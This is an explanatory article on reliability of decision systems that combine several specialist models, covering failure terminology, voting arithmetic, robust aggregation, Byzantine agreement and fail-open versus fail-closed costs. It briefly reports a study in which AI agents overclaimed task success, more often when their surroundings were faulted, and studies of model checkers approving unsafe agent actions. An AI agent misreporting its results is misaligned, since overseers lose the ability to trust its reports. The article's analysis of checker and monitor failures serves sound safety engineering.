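# How decision systems behave when one specialist model fails

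## Specialist models, the ways they fail, and what is measured

In many automated decision systems, several specialised models each assess one aspect of a case, and another component combines their outputs into a single decision to accept the case, reject it, or pass it to a person. The system's reliability depends on how good the models are and on what happens to the decision when one of them stops producing outputs or produces wrong ones. Engineers have studied component failure in computer hardware and ordinary software for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

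Refund requests at an online retailer are a simple example. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade the work of other models, lists the rules for an automated refund agent. The agent must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the item's refund policy, confirm eligibility before paying, and refund exactly the authorised amount. Suppose the retailer uses one model to verify the customer's identity, a second to compare the order with the policy, and a third to check the amount.

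Each of the three is a *specialist*, a model or other component that judges one aspect of a case and passes its output on. The *combiner* is the rule, model or person that turns the specialists' outputs into one decision, the *verdict*. *Abstention* means declining to give a verdict. Either a specialist or the whole system can abstain. *Escalation* means passing the case to a stronger model or a person instead of deciding it. A request is unsafe if carrying it out would be wrong, for instance because the customer is an impostor.

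In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study a gate with the same structure, which returns commit, block or defer before an AI agent's proposed action runs on live software. In one of their examples, the agent proposes to move a database from version 4 of its layout to version 5, which requires a compatible design and a valid approval. The database's own guard checks for compatibility and duplicate execution but not for approval, so a pass from the guard is no evidence that the approval is still valid.

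### Four arrangements

In a parallel vote, the specialists judge the same case separately and the combiner counts their votes. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, write the rule as m-of-q, meaning the system goes ahead if at least m of its q reviewers approve. A voting system also needs a rule for missing votes. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) took majority votes over groups of three models. If a missing answer left a group tied, so that the group had no answer, it scored the group as wrong.

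In a chain, one specialist's output is the next one's input. The order lookup feeds the policy check, which feeds the amount calculation, so an early mistake carries through to the later steps.

A cascade starts with a specialist that takes little compute and passes the hard cases to a stronger one. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on dividing up difficult problems, describes this as abstention with a fallback, in which the first stage commits only if its confidence score reaches a threshold. The weakness is that a first stage that is confidently wrong never passes the case on.

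The last arrangement puts a final judge over the specialists, usually a language model that reads their reports and may overrule them. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) tested language models placed above an imperfect tool for diagnosing industrial faults. Such a judge can adopt wrong advice or fail to use correct advice. In the experiment on process faults, failing to use correct advice was far more common. An explicit instruction on how to arbitrate made the models adopt wrong advice less often but neglect correct advice more often.

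### Fault, error and failure

The standard vocabulary goes back to a joint committee on terminology that two professional bodies set up in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) refines it and distinguishes three words that people mix up in everyday speech. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or presumed cause of the error. Many errors never affect the service the system delivers, and a fault is dormant until it produces an error.

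The same scheme applies at each level of a system, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. Suppose the retailer's order database supplies an old delivery date, which is a fault from the policy specialist's perspective. The specialist then works with a wrong date (an error) and reports "eligible" (a failure). For the refund system as a whole, that report is only a fault. If the combiner stops the payment for some other reason, the system has not failed.

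Learned models fit this a little awkwardly, because a classifier that is right 95 times in 100 has no broken part when it gets the other five wrong. He and Yu add that a reviewer can follow its protocol exactly and still return an invalid judgement if it starts from a false premise.

### Kinds of specialist failure

What the combiner can see matters most. A *visible failure* is a crash, a timeout, a missing output. A *silent failure* is a wrong output that looks like a normal one. (Older papers can mislead here: Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a component that delivers nothing at all, and call a failure without a warning signal "unsignaled".)

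Designers can choose how a system responds to a visible failure. It can *fail closed*, rejecting the case when a needed component has failed, or *fail open*, accepting it. It can also switch to a *fallback*, a simpler or older component that replaces the main one. All three responses require the combiner to distinguish "no answer" from "no". The checker in *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) makes this distinction by marking each requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown. A violated requirement leads to denial. An unknown one leads to a request for the missing evidence, to a human reviewer if the missing item is an approval, or to an abort if the check runs out of its budget.

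Some designs deliberately turn silent failures into visible ones. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes a wrapper that estimates the uncertainty of each of a classifier's predictions and withholds the doubtful ones. Let the classifier be right with probability α and wrong with probability ε = 1 − α. If, over all cases, the wrapper withholds a right answer with probability φ_c and a wrong one with probability φ_m, the system receives a right answer with probability α − φ_c and a wrong one with probability ε − φ_m. With 100 cases and α = 0.90, a wrapper that withholds 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 5 of the 90 right ones leaves 85 right, 2 wrong and 13 missing. The wrapper can never increase the number of right answers. Its only benefit is that 8 silent failures become gaps the system can detect, and in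 exchange 5 right answers become gaps too.

A failing specialist may approve everything, reject everything, answer at random, or favor one answer without always giving it. One that approves everything is hard to notice when most cases are safe. If 95% of refund requests are legitimate, for example, it is right 95% of the time. Models that check answers often favor one verdict. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a wrong check were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Most of the checking errors were approvals of wrong answers.

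The third property is duration. A permanent failure lasts until someone repairs it, a transient one occurs and disappears, and an intermittent one comes and goes. Asking the model again can fix a transient failure but not a permanent one. Zheng and colleagues had one small model check the same proposals twice with different random seeds. It approved 75.0% of the unsafe proposals the first time and 75.4% the second. Bad luck in sampling is therefore unlikely to explain either rate, though the model may not have approved the same unsafe proposals both times.

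The failures described so far each involve one specialist. In a *common-cause failure*, several specialists fail together because they share an input, a tool, training data or a weakness.

### Rates from one table

Every measure in this field comes from counting how many safe and unsafe cases received each verdict. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 refund requests.

| | Accept | Reject | Escalate | Total |
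|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 810 | 45 | 45 | 900 |
| Unsafe | 12 | 70 | 18 | 100 |

The *unsafe acceptance rate* is the share of unsafe cases that the system accepts, here 12 of 100, or 12%. The *wrongful rejection rate* is the share of safe cases that it rejects, here 45 of 900, or 5%. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that it decides, here 937 of 1,000, or 93.7%. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that it decides correctly. Here it accepts 810 safe cases and rejects 70 unsafe ones, so accuracy is 880 of 1,000, or 88.0%. Many papers leave out escalated cases when they report accuracy, which here gives 880 of 937, or 93.9%.

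Accuracy is a poor guide to safety. A system that accepted all 1,000 requests would be 90.0% accurate, two points better than the system in the table, but its unsafe acceptance rate would be 100%. Zheng and colleagues found the same reversal in tests of real checkers. A checker that read data from the same upstream source as the agent was 60.1% accurate and approved 75.0% of unsafe proposals. A different checker with access to an independent copy of the data was less accurate, at 53.7%, but approved only 25.4% of unsafe proposals. It also rejected 62.8% of safe proposals, compared with 12.1% for the first checker.

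Error rates must be reported with coverage, since a system that escalates every case never accepts an unsafe one. *Audit-First VAPO* (2026), which tests a filter on proposed training updates, reports coverage together with harm among admitted proposals and harm among all proposals, so readers can tell when a gain comes only from abstaining. Definitions of coverage vary. Avižienis and colleagues use the term for the effectiveness of a fault-tolerance technique, while the "safe automated coverage" of Zheng and colleagues counts only tasks that end safely in the intended state without a deferral.

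### Two denominators

The unsafe acceptance rate divides accepted errors by all unsafe cases. Other papers divide the same errors by all accepted cases, which the literature on classifiers that may abstain calls *selective risk*. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces that literature back to work by Chow in 1970. Both measures are legitimate, and they can have very different values.

Two medical studies report real counts. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, tested an automated check on videos of gallbladder surgery. Before the surgeon places the first clip, the check either confirms that the anatomy is properly exposed or calls for another look. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) added a verification layer to a model that reads orthopedic notes. In that study, an "unsafe case" is a wrong prediction.

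| Accepted errors | Share of all unsafe cases | Share of all accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refund example: 12 | 12% (of 100) | 1.5% (of 822) |
| Surgical videos: 25 | 10.5% (of 238) | 46% (of 54) |
| Orthopedic notes: about 564 | 40% (of 1,425) | 16% (of 3,615) |

The unsafe acceptance rate can be higher or lower than the unsafe share of accepted cases. If u is the unsafe share of all cases, r the unsafe acceptance rate and s the share of safe cases that the system accepts, then the unsafe share of accepted cases is ur / (ur + (1 − u)s). Unsafe refunds are rare in the invented example, so most accepted refunds are safe and this share is low. In the surgical test, 238 of 300 videos were unsafe and the check confirmed fewer than half of the safe ones, and both facts raise the share.

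The choice of measure can decide whether a change counts as an improvement. Xiang and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, which cut false confirmations from 25 to 7 and the unsafe acceptance rate from 10.5% to 2.9%. Total confirmations also fell, from 54 to 15, so the share that were false barely changed, from 46% to 47%. A hospital that counts false confirmations per year would welcome the stricter threshold, but a surgeon would have no more reason than before to trust any given confirmation.

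Papers sometimes use the same name for rates with different denominators. The "miss rate" of 3.2% in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) is the estimated share of wrong claims among 14,274 accepted ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, a miss rate is the share of errors that the overseer lets through. "False-positive rate" also varies in meaning. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents, divides false alarms by all safe cases, whereas *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) divides false flags by all flags. Under the second definition, the rate can rise even when a reviewer raises fewer false flags. A more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so its rate rose from 9% to 13%.

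An overall rate can also hide where the errors fall. In the surgical test, the 10.5% rate was an average of 8.5% on videos that none of the three panel experts had passed and 20.5% on videos that one had passed.

### Comparison with a fault-free run

*Fault injection* means causing a chosen failure on purpose to measure how the system responds. The result means little unless the same cases are also run without the fault, because systems make mistakes even when nothing is broken. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) paired each faulted task with a fault-free version. Averaged over 16 models, the agents overclaimed success in 39.8% of runs with a fault in their surroundings and 27.4% of runs without one, so the effect of the fault was 12.4 percentage points.

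Differences are safer to compare than ratios. He and Yu report both for a simulated vote of three reviewers on 450 unsafe tasks. A fault in the shared observations raised unsafe approvals from 0.4% to 99.6% (224 times as many). A fault in the reviewers' shared computation raised them from 0.2% to 82.2% (370 times as many). The second fault caused a smaller increase but has the larger ratio because its baseline was one unsafe approval instead of two.

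Measuring one difference is not enough either. Suppose that in the invented refund table, any one specialist's rejection blocks a request. The identity specialist alone was responsible for 30 of the 70 correct rejections and 15 of the 45 wrongful ones, and it now fails by approving every request. The system then accepts all 45 of the requests that this specialist alone had blocked. Accuracy drops only from 88.0% to 86.5%, which could be mistaken for noise, but the unsafe acceptance rate rises from 12% to 42%. If the specialist instead rejects every request, the unsafe acceptance rate falls to zero and the retailer refunds nobody. How much a single failure changes the system's decisions depends heavily on the voting rule.

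Researchers hold the cases fixed in different ways. Zheng and colleagues recorded 5,760 proposals and 28,362 checker calls, then replayed every policy over the same recordings so that no policy could do better by getting easier cases. Replay is valid only for components that act after the recorded part. If a fault would have changed what the agent did next, the recording no longer shows what would have happened, and the experimenter has to rerun the system from the point of the fault. Zheng and colleagues did this in a separate experiment, in which the agent received new evidence and could revise its proposal once.

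## What voting theory predicts when one specialist is wrong

For simple voting rules, the damage that one broken specialist can do is easy to calculate. Economists have studied the same arithmetic in committees. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analyzed groups of n people who each approve or reject a project, which goes ahead if enough of them approve.

### The chance that a vote accepts a case

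Suppose each of n specialists approves a certain kind of case with probability p. The probability that one particular set of j specialists approves while the other n − j reject is p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), and there are C(n, j) = n! / (j!(n − j)!) such sets. An m-of-n vote accepts the case if j is at least m, so the probability of acceptance is

h(m, n, p) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), summed from j = m to j = n.

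The formula applies once to safe cases and once to unsafe ones, with a different p each time. In an invented example, three specialists each approve 95% of safe cases and 10% of unsafe ones, and 10% of all cases are unsafe. Under a 2-of-3 vote, an unsafe case gets through if exactly two specialists approve it (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three do (0.1³ = 0.001), so the unsafe acceptance rate is 2.8%. The vote accepts 99.3% of safe cases, and its accuracy is 99.1%. One specialist alone would be 94.5% accurate and accept 10% of unsafe cases.

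Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the specialists err independently. Among unsafe cases, one specialist's approval must not change the probability that the others approve, and the same must hold among safe cases. All the voting figures below depend on this strong assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that specialists that never communicate can still err together because they all receive the same misleading evidence. If the three specialists in the example always erred on the same cases, the vote would accept 10% of unsafe cases, the same as one specialist.

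### Fixing one vote

If one specialist approves everything, the system needs only m − 1 approvals from the other n − 1, so the probability of acceptance becomes h(m − 1, n − 1, p). If the specialist rejects everything, all m approvals must come from the others, which gives h(m, n − 1, p). In the example, a specialist stuck on approve turns the 2-of-3 vote into a 1-of-2 vote, and unsafe acceptance rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A specialist stuck on reject turns it into a 2-of-2 vote, and unsafe acceptance falls to 0.1² = 1%.

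| Rule | Condition | Unsafe acceptance | Wrongful rejection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval suffices (1-of-3) | All work | 27.1% | 0.01% | 97.3% |
| | One stuck on approve | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |
| | One stuck on reject | 19.0% | 0.3% | 97.9% |
| Majority (2-of-3) | All work | 2.8% | 0.7% | 99.1% |
| | One stuck on approve | 19.0% | 0.3% | 97.9% |
| | One stuck on reject | 1.0% | 9.8% | 91.1% |
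| Unanimity (3-of-3) | All work | 0.1% | 14.3% | 87.2% |
| | One stuck on approve | 1.0% | 9.8% | 91.1% |
| | One stuck on reject | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |

Under majority voting, a specialist stuck on approve is more dangerous than one stuck on reject, even though it lowers accuracy less. In 1,000 cases, a specialist stuck on approve leads to 19 unsafe acceptances and about 2 wrongful rejections, while one stuck on reject leads to 1 unsafe acceptance and about 88 wrongful rejections. Accuracy counts every error equally, so the specialist stuck on reject looks about four times as bad.

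The ranking also depends on the mix of cases. When more than about 35% of cases are unsafe, the stuck approver lowers accuracy more than the stuck rejector does. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, accuracy would be 90.4% with the stuck approver and 94.6% with the stuck rejector. A team that tests on a balanced set and a team that watches live traffic could therefore disagree about which failure is worse, even if both measure accuracy correctly.

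Under unanimity, a specialist stuck on approve raises accuracy from 87.2% to 91.1%, because with one fewer real check the system rejects one safe case in ten instead of one in seven. But the system also accepts 1% of unsafe cases instead of 0.1%, so anyone who monitored only accuracy would mistake the failure for an improvement. When one approval is enough, a specialist stuck on reject improves both accuracy and the unsafe acceptance rate, because the rule was too lenient. Under the same rule, a specialist stuck on approve makes the system accept every case.

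A single vote changes the outcome only when exactly m − 1 of the other specialists approve. In the 2-of-3 vote, this happens when the other two disagree, which they do on 18% of unsafe cases and 9.5% of safe ones. That 18% is the whole difference between the 19% and 1% unsafe acceptance rates in the table. Changing a vote from reject to approve can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, so as long as the other two specialists keep working as before, no fault in the third can push unsafe acceptance above 19% or below 1%.

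Other faults fall within this range. If the broken specialist approves half of all cases at random, the system accepts 95% of safe cases and 10% of unsafe ones, the same as one healthy specialist alone. If it is wrong every time, the system combines the 19% unsafe acceptance caused by a stuck approver with the 9.8% wrongful rejection caused by a stuck rejecter, and its accuracy is 89.3%. One healthy specialist accepts only 10% of unsafe cases, so the retailer would catch more of them with one working model than with two working models and a stuck approver. Adding specialists reduces the effect of a fault. Under a 3-of-5 vote with the same error rates, a stuck approver raises unsafe acceptance from 0.9% to 5.2%.

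The best-known theorem about majorities, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785, is that a majority becomes more reliable as it grows if its members err independently and each is right more than half the time. A stuck approver meets this standard of accuracy because most cases are safe. Later versions of the theorem, also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can require each voter to be right more than half the time on safe cases and on unsafe cases separately. The stuck approver fails that requirement because it gets every unsafe case wrong.

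### How strict the rule should be

Requiring more approvals makes a group accept fewer projects, both good and bad, so the best threshold depends on how serious it is to accept a bad project compared with rejecting a good one. Sah and Stiglitz show that majority rule is best in one special case, where members are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, and where accepting every project unscreened would break even on average.

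By the same reasoning, when all three specialists in the example are working, the 2-of-3 vote is better than unanimity unless the harm from accepting an unsafe case is more than about 45 times the benefit of accepting a safe one. It is better than the one-approval rule unless the harm is less than about a quarter of the benefit. If one specialist always approves, unanimity becomes better than the 2-of-3 vote once the harm exceeds 4.75 times the benefit. A designer who expects specialists to fail by approving therefore has a reason to require more approvals than the error rates of working specialists would justify.

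Sah and Stiglitz also analyze a hierarchy, in which a project goes up to the next level only if the level below has approved it. The hierarchy accepts the same projects as a unanimous committee of the same size but needs fewer evaluations. The unanimity rows of the table therefore also describe a series of approvals in which any stage can stop the case.

### Averages and medians

Many combiners receive scores instead of votes. Suppose three specialists give an impostor's refund request safety scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the combiner approves requests with a combined score of at least 0.5. The mean and the median are both 0.2, so either would reject the request. If the first specialist breaks and gives 1.0 instead of 0.1, the mean rises to 0.5 and the retailer pays the impostor, while the median rises only to 0.3 and the combiner still rejects the request.

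Statisticians measure this kind of resistance with the *breakdown point*, which *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces to Hampel's 1968 doctoral dissertation. For a finite sample, it is the smallest share of the inputs that can move the result arbitrarily far when replaced with arbitrary values. For the mean, one bad value out of n is enough if it is large enough. For the median, about half the values have to be bad, as *A method for sparse and robust independent component analysis* (2025) explains, so with three scores it takes two bad ones.

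*Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) points out that a bounded distance measure has no breakdown point, because nothing can move arbitrarily far. If scores run from 0 to 1, one of three specialists can shift the mean by at most a third, but that was still enough to get the impostor paid.

The limit disappears if the combiner averages the scores' log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Confidently wrong specialists do the most harm under this kind of rule. For example, scores of 0.2 and 0.3 become −1.39 and −0.85, but a broken specialist's score of 0.999999 becomes +13.8, and the average of the three corresponds to a 98% probability that the request is safe.

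A median can still give the wrong verdict. The median of three scores reaches the threshold exactly when at least two of the scores do, so it is equivalent to a 2-of-3 vote. If the specialists' scores reach the threshold as often as the specialists approved cases in the example, a specialist stuck on approval still raises unsafe acceptance from 2.8% to 19%.

A combiner can also take a weighted median, in which some specialists count more than others. The result stays bounded as long as corrupted inputs hold less than half of the total weight, according to *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026). A weighted median therefore can't protect against a specialist that holds more than half of the weight.

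### When the most trusted specialist fails

If specialists err independently and their true accuracies are known, the best voting rule weights each specialist's vote by the log-odds of that specialist being right, so more accurate specialists get more weight. Nitzan and Paroush proved this in 1982, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) builds on their result.

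If one specialist is right 99% of the time and two are right 90% of the time, on safe and unsafe cases alike, and both kinds of case are equally common, their weights are 4.60, 2.20 and 2.20. The two weaker specialists together have less weight than the strong one, so the strong one decides every case.

| Strongest specialist | Accuracy with optimal weights | Accuracy with equal votes |
|---|---|---|
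| Works | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 90% |
| Is always wrong | 0% | 81% |

The optimal weights gain 0.2 percentage points when everything works and lose 40 or 81 points when the strongest specialist fails. This is consistent with the theorem because, as *Towards Group Learning* (2022) notes, the rule is optimal when the accuracies used in it are the true ones. A specialist that starts answering at random should have a weight of log 1 = 0, but a combiner that learned its weights before the failure still gives it 4.60.

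Combiners that learn from data can have the same problem. According to *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019), standard training of a neural network that merges several sources does not guarantee robustness to noise in just one of them. The paper offers two training algorithms meant to add that robustness without hurting performance on clean data. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) had warned against putting too much weight on any single input, particularly where sensors can fail. The usual remedy was to penalize large weights so that training spreads them more evenly, but they considered this too generic and designed a method specifically for handling deleted inputs.

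Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, argue for relying on the best members of a group. Their motivating example is a road intersection where several self-driving cars have different views of a pedestrian. In their main simulation, they gave 20 systems random quality scores and then assigned each system true or false beliefs, with higher-quality systems wrong less often. Across 100 random assignments, 52.7% of the beliefs were wrong before any sharing.

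The researchers then compared rules for sharing beliefs. Under the most-expert rule, every system adopts the best system's belief. Under the two-expert rule, a system changes its belief only if two better systems both contradict it. Under majority rule, the whole group decides.

| Rule | Errors introduced | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Most expert | 3% | 50.4% |
| Two experts | 2% | 50.8% |
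| Majority | 50% | 8% |

These percentages cannot all be shares of the full set of beliefs, since only 47.3% of beliefs were right at the start and the majority rule could not have made more than that wrong. The ranking is more informative than the exact values. Requiring more experts to agree made the rules less likely to change a belief, and corrections fell to 46.7% with three experts and 33.35% with four.

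The poor result for majority voting is expected under Condorcet's theorem, because the average member of this group was wrong more than half the time. In another test with four groups of differing quality, majority voting beat the two-expert rule only in the best group, where error rates ranged from 0 to 22%. In the two weakest groups, every rule introduced more errors than it corrected.

These experiments don't test what happens when a trusted specialist fails. Saidi and colleagues set the experts' error rates lower than the other systems' and never made the top expert fail. The rules' definitions imply that if the best system is stuck on a wrong belief, the most-expert rule passes that belief to all the others. Under the two-expert rule, the belief spreads immediately only if the second-best system is wrong as well. Otherwise, the systems further down keep their own beliefs until two neighbors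 in the ranking agree. The one-point difference between the two rules in the table is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare after a failure.

### A combiner that makes mistakes

All the calculations so far assume that the combiner counts correctly. Von Neumann (1952) dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956. He asked whether a machine can be reliable if every part, including those that take the votes, sometimes malfunctions.

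The basic part is a "majority organ" with three inputs and one output. Let each input be wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and let the organ itself malfunction with probability ε, in which case it outputs the opposite of the majority. At least two of the inputs are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the inputs mislead a working organ or if the organ malfunctions on good inputs, so the new error probability is

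η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

In the refund example, a combiner that reverses its verdict in 1% of cases raises the unsafe acceptance rate of the 2-of-3 vote from 2.8% to 3.7%. Even with perfect specialists, the rate would be 1%. Von Neumann observed that a machine cannot be more reliable than the last component, which produces its output. Adding specialists therefore cannot reduce the errors that a final judge makes by itself.

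In a long computation, the output of one vote becomes an input to the next, so the formula applies repeatedly. If ε is below 1/6 and the error starts below one half, the error settles at roughly ε + 3ε². An organ that fails 8% of the time gives a long-run error of about 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, each round of voting moves the error closer to 50%, and eventually the output is no better than a coin toss. The 1/6 limit applies to the most favorable arrangement. The full construction in the lectures, which triples the network at every step, needs ε below 0.73%.

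To get past the limit of the last component, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and as "no" if at most 7% are. No single part decides the output, so the designer can make the chance of a malfunction as small as needed by adding wires. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 2.7% of operations, and one of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of the time. A refund system cannot fully escape the limit this way, because at some point a single component has to either send the money or not.

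The theory assumes that each part fails at a constant rate, regardless of its inputs and history. Von Neumann called this unrealistic and noted that failure rates may vary over time, with conditions, and from part to part. The calculation for a stuck specialist covers one such case, in which a part's behavior has changed permanently.

### Agreement among several combiners

A retailer might run copies of the combiner on several servers so that one broken server cannot misdirect a payment. The copies then have to agree, which is difficult because a faulty component can send different values to different recipients. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) compares this to generals surrounding a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors.

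Three participants cannot reliably agree on a verdict when one of them is faulty. Suppose the identity specialist sends its verdict to servers A and B. A receives "genuine", but B reports that it received "impostor". Either B is broken and misreports, or the specialist is broken and sent two different verdicts. A has to follow the specialist's verdict if the specialist is working, and because A cannot tell the two cases apart, it must follow the verdict it received directly in both. The same reasoning applies to B, so when the specialist is broken, A and B act on different verdicts.

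In general, tolerating f faulty participants takes at least 3f + 1 participants. With four, the specialist sends its verdict to three servers, each server passes on what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three values. If one server is broken, the other two still have two correct values out of three. If the specialist is broken, all three servers have the same set of values and so reach the same result. A single reliable combiner needs only 2f + 1 specialists to outvote f faulty ones, provided that all the others are right. The 3f + 1 bound no longer applies if participants can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, because B could then no longer misreport what the specialist sent. The proofs also assume that a recipient can detect a missing message.

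Lamport and colleagues' solution guarantees that all working servers use the same value and that, if the specialist is working, this is the value it sent. But if the specialist's verdict is wrong, the servers agree on a wrong verdict. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and they recommend several separate input devices for important inputs.

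"The Byzantine Generals Problem" also argues that a majority vote is robust because a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That may be fair for a choice between attack and retreat, but an impostor's refund request has a right answer even when the working specialists disagree about it. In the three-specialist example, the two working specialists disagree on 18% of unsafe cases, and a third specialist stuck on approve gets all of those cases accepted.

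## What the system should do when a specialist is missing or suspect

When a specialist fails visibly, the combiner can detect the missing vote, so the designer can decide in advance how the system should respond. Suppose the retailer's identity specialist times out while the other two keep working. The retailer can ignore the missing vote, count it as a rejection or an approval, use a fallback model, escalate the request, or stop processing refunds until the specialist is back.

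With equal votes, ignoring one of three specialists has the same effect as counting its vote as a rejection if the combiner then requires both of the others to approve, or as an approval if it requires only one. A programmer can make this choice by accident. If the remaining scores are 0.8 and 0.6, their average is 0.7 and the request passes a threshold of 0.5. If the software stores the missing score as zero and divides by three, the average is 0.47 and the request fails.

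### The cost of each response

Suppose the specialist is absent for 1,000 requests, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. The other two each approve 95% of safe requests and 10% of unsafe ones, independently. On average, both approve 812.25 safe requests and 1 unsafe one, and both reject 2.25 safe requests and 81 unsafe ones. They disagree on the other 103.5, of which 85.5 are safe and 18 are unsafe. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the missing vote could change the outcome only for these 103.5 requests.

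The table gives losses in units of one wrongful rejection. R is the loss from one unsafe acceptance, so R = 100 means that paying one impostor is as bad as refusing 100 honest customers. The fallback is a hypothetical weaker model that approves 90% of safe requests and 20% of unsafe ones. Reviewers make no mistakes, and each review counts as half a wrongful rejection.

| Response | Unsafe accepted | Safe rejected | Reviews | Cost, R = 1 | Cost, R = 10 | Cost, R = 100 |
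|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as approval | 19 | 2.25 | 0 | 21 | 192 | 1,902 |
| Count as rejection | 1 | 87.75 | 0 | 89 | 98 | 188 |
| Use the fallback | 4.6 | 10.8 | 0 | 15 | 57 | 471 |
| Escalate split requests | 1 | 2.25 | 103.5 | 55 | 64 | 154 |
| Stop and refuse everyone | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The fallback results in the smallest loss when R is 1 or 10, and escalation does when R is 100. Counting the specialist's absence as a rejection is better than counting it as an approval when R exceeds 4.75. Stopping is better than automatic rejection only if R exceeds about 812.

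If review is perfect, escalation and automatic rejection each accept one unsafe request, so the choice between them doesn't depend on R. Escalation avoids 85.5 wrongful rejections but requires 103.5 reviews, so it is the better choice when one review is less than 85.5 / 103.5, or about 0.83, times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

At R = 100, if reviewers approve 4.75% of the unsafe requests they see, the added harm cancels the benefit of escalation, even if their time is free. A retailer whose reviewers miss one impostor in twenty (5%) would therefore do better to reject every split request automatically. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers can keep their error rate below 4.75%.

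The fallback does badly at R = 100 because the 2-of-3 rule is too lenient when an unsafe acceptance counts so heavily. Even with an exact copy of the missing specialist, the cost would be 287, compared with 188 for automatic rejection. Unanimity is better than the 2-of-3 rule once R exceeds about 45, even with all three specialists working, and counting an absence as a rejection makes the 2-of-3 rule stricter.

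All these figures assume that the specialist is equally likely to fail on safe and unsafe requests. If forged documents take longer to process and therefore time out twice as often, the ratio of unsafe to safe requests doubles among those with a missing vote. The value of R at which the retailer should stop counting absences as approvals then falls from 4.75 to about 2.4.

### When failing open is right

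Failing open makes sense when refusing service is the main harm. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, gives the example of a system that looks for false complaints at police stations. Citizens must be able to file a complaint at any station at any time, so the designers run the system in several data centers.

If all the data centers failed anyway, a station that refused unscreened complaints would turn away genuine victims, while one that accepted them all would give officers some false complaints to investigate. Suppose the counts are the same as in the refund example, but accepting a false complaint is half as bad as refusing a genuine one. Counting a missing vote as an approval then causes about 12 units of harm, and counting it as a rejection causes about 88.

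Designers can also reduce the harm that wrong decisions cause. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around unreliable models, discusses actions that users can undo and decisions that they can appeal. If the retailer can cancel a payment the next day, an unsafe acceptance does less damage and the case for failing closed is weaker. A quick appeal reduces the damage from a wrongful rejection, which strengthens that case.

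A system can often keep running under tighter limits. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a driverless train that loses its laser sensor and continues on cameras alone, at a lower speed and keeping more distance from possible obstacles. The retailer could similarly keep paying small refunds and hold large ones while the identity specialist is down.

Stopping is safe only if the system has a safe state to stop in. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, compare several kinds of vehicle. A car can brake when its pedestrian detector withholds an answer, and a railway system can shut down a component that has produced no output for many cycles. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers have to make it able to continue without the answer.

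### Chow's reject option

The cost table treats all split requests alike because the combiner receives only votes. If the combiner also has a probability that each request is unsafe, it can choose the response with the lowest expected cost for that request. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) is the classic treatment. In this literature, "reject" means abstaining from classification, not turning down a request.

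Chow's model sets one penalty for a wrong classification and another for abstaining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) explains that the best strategy is to abstain whenever the expected penalty for deciding is greater than the penalty for abstaining.

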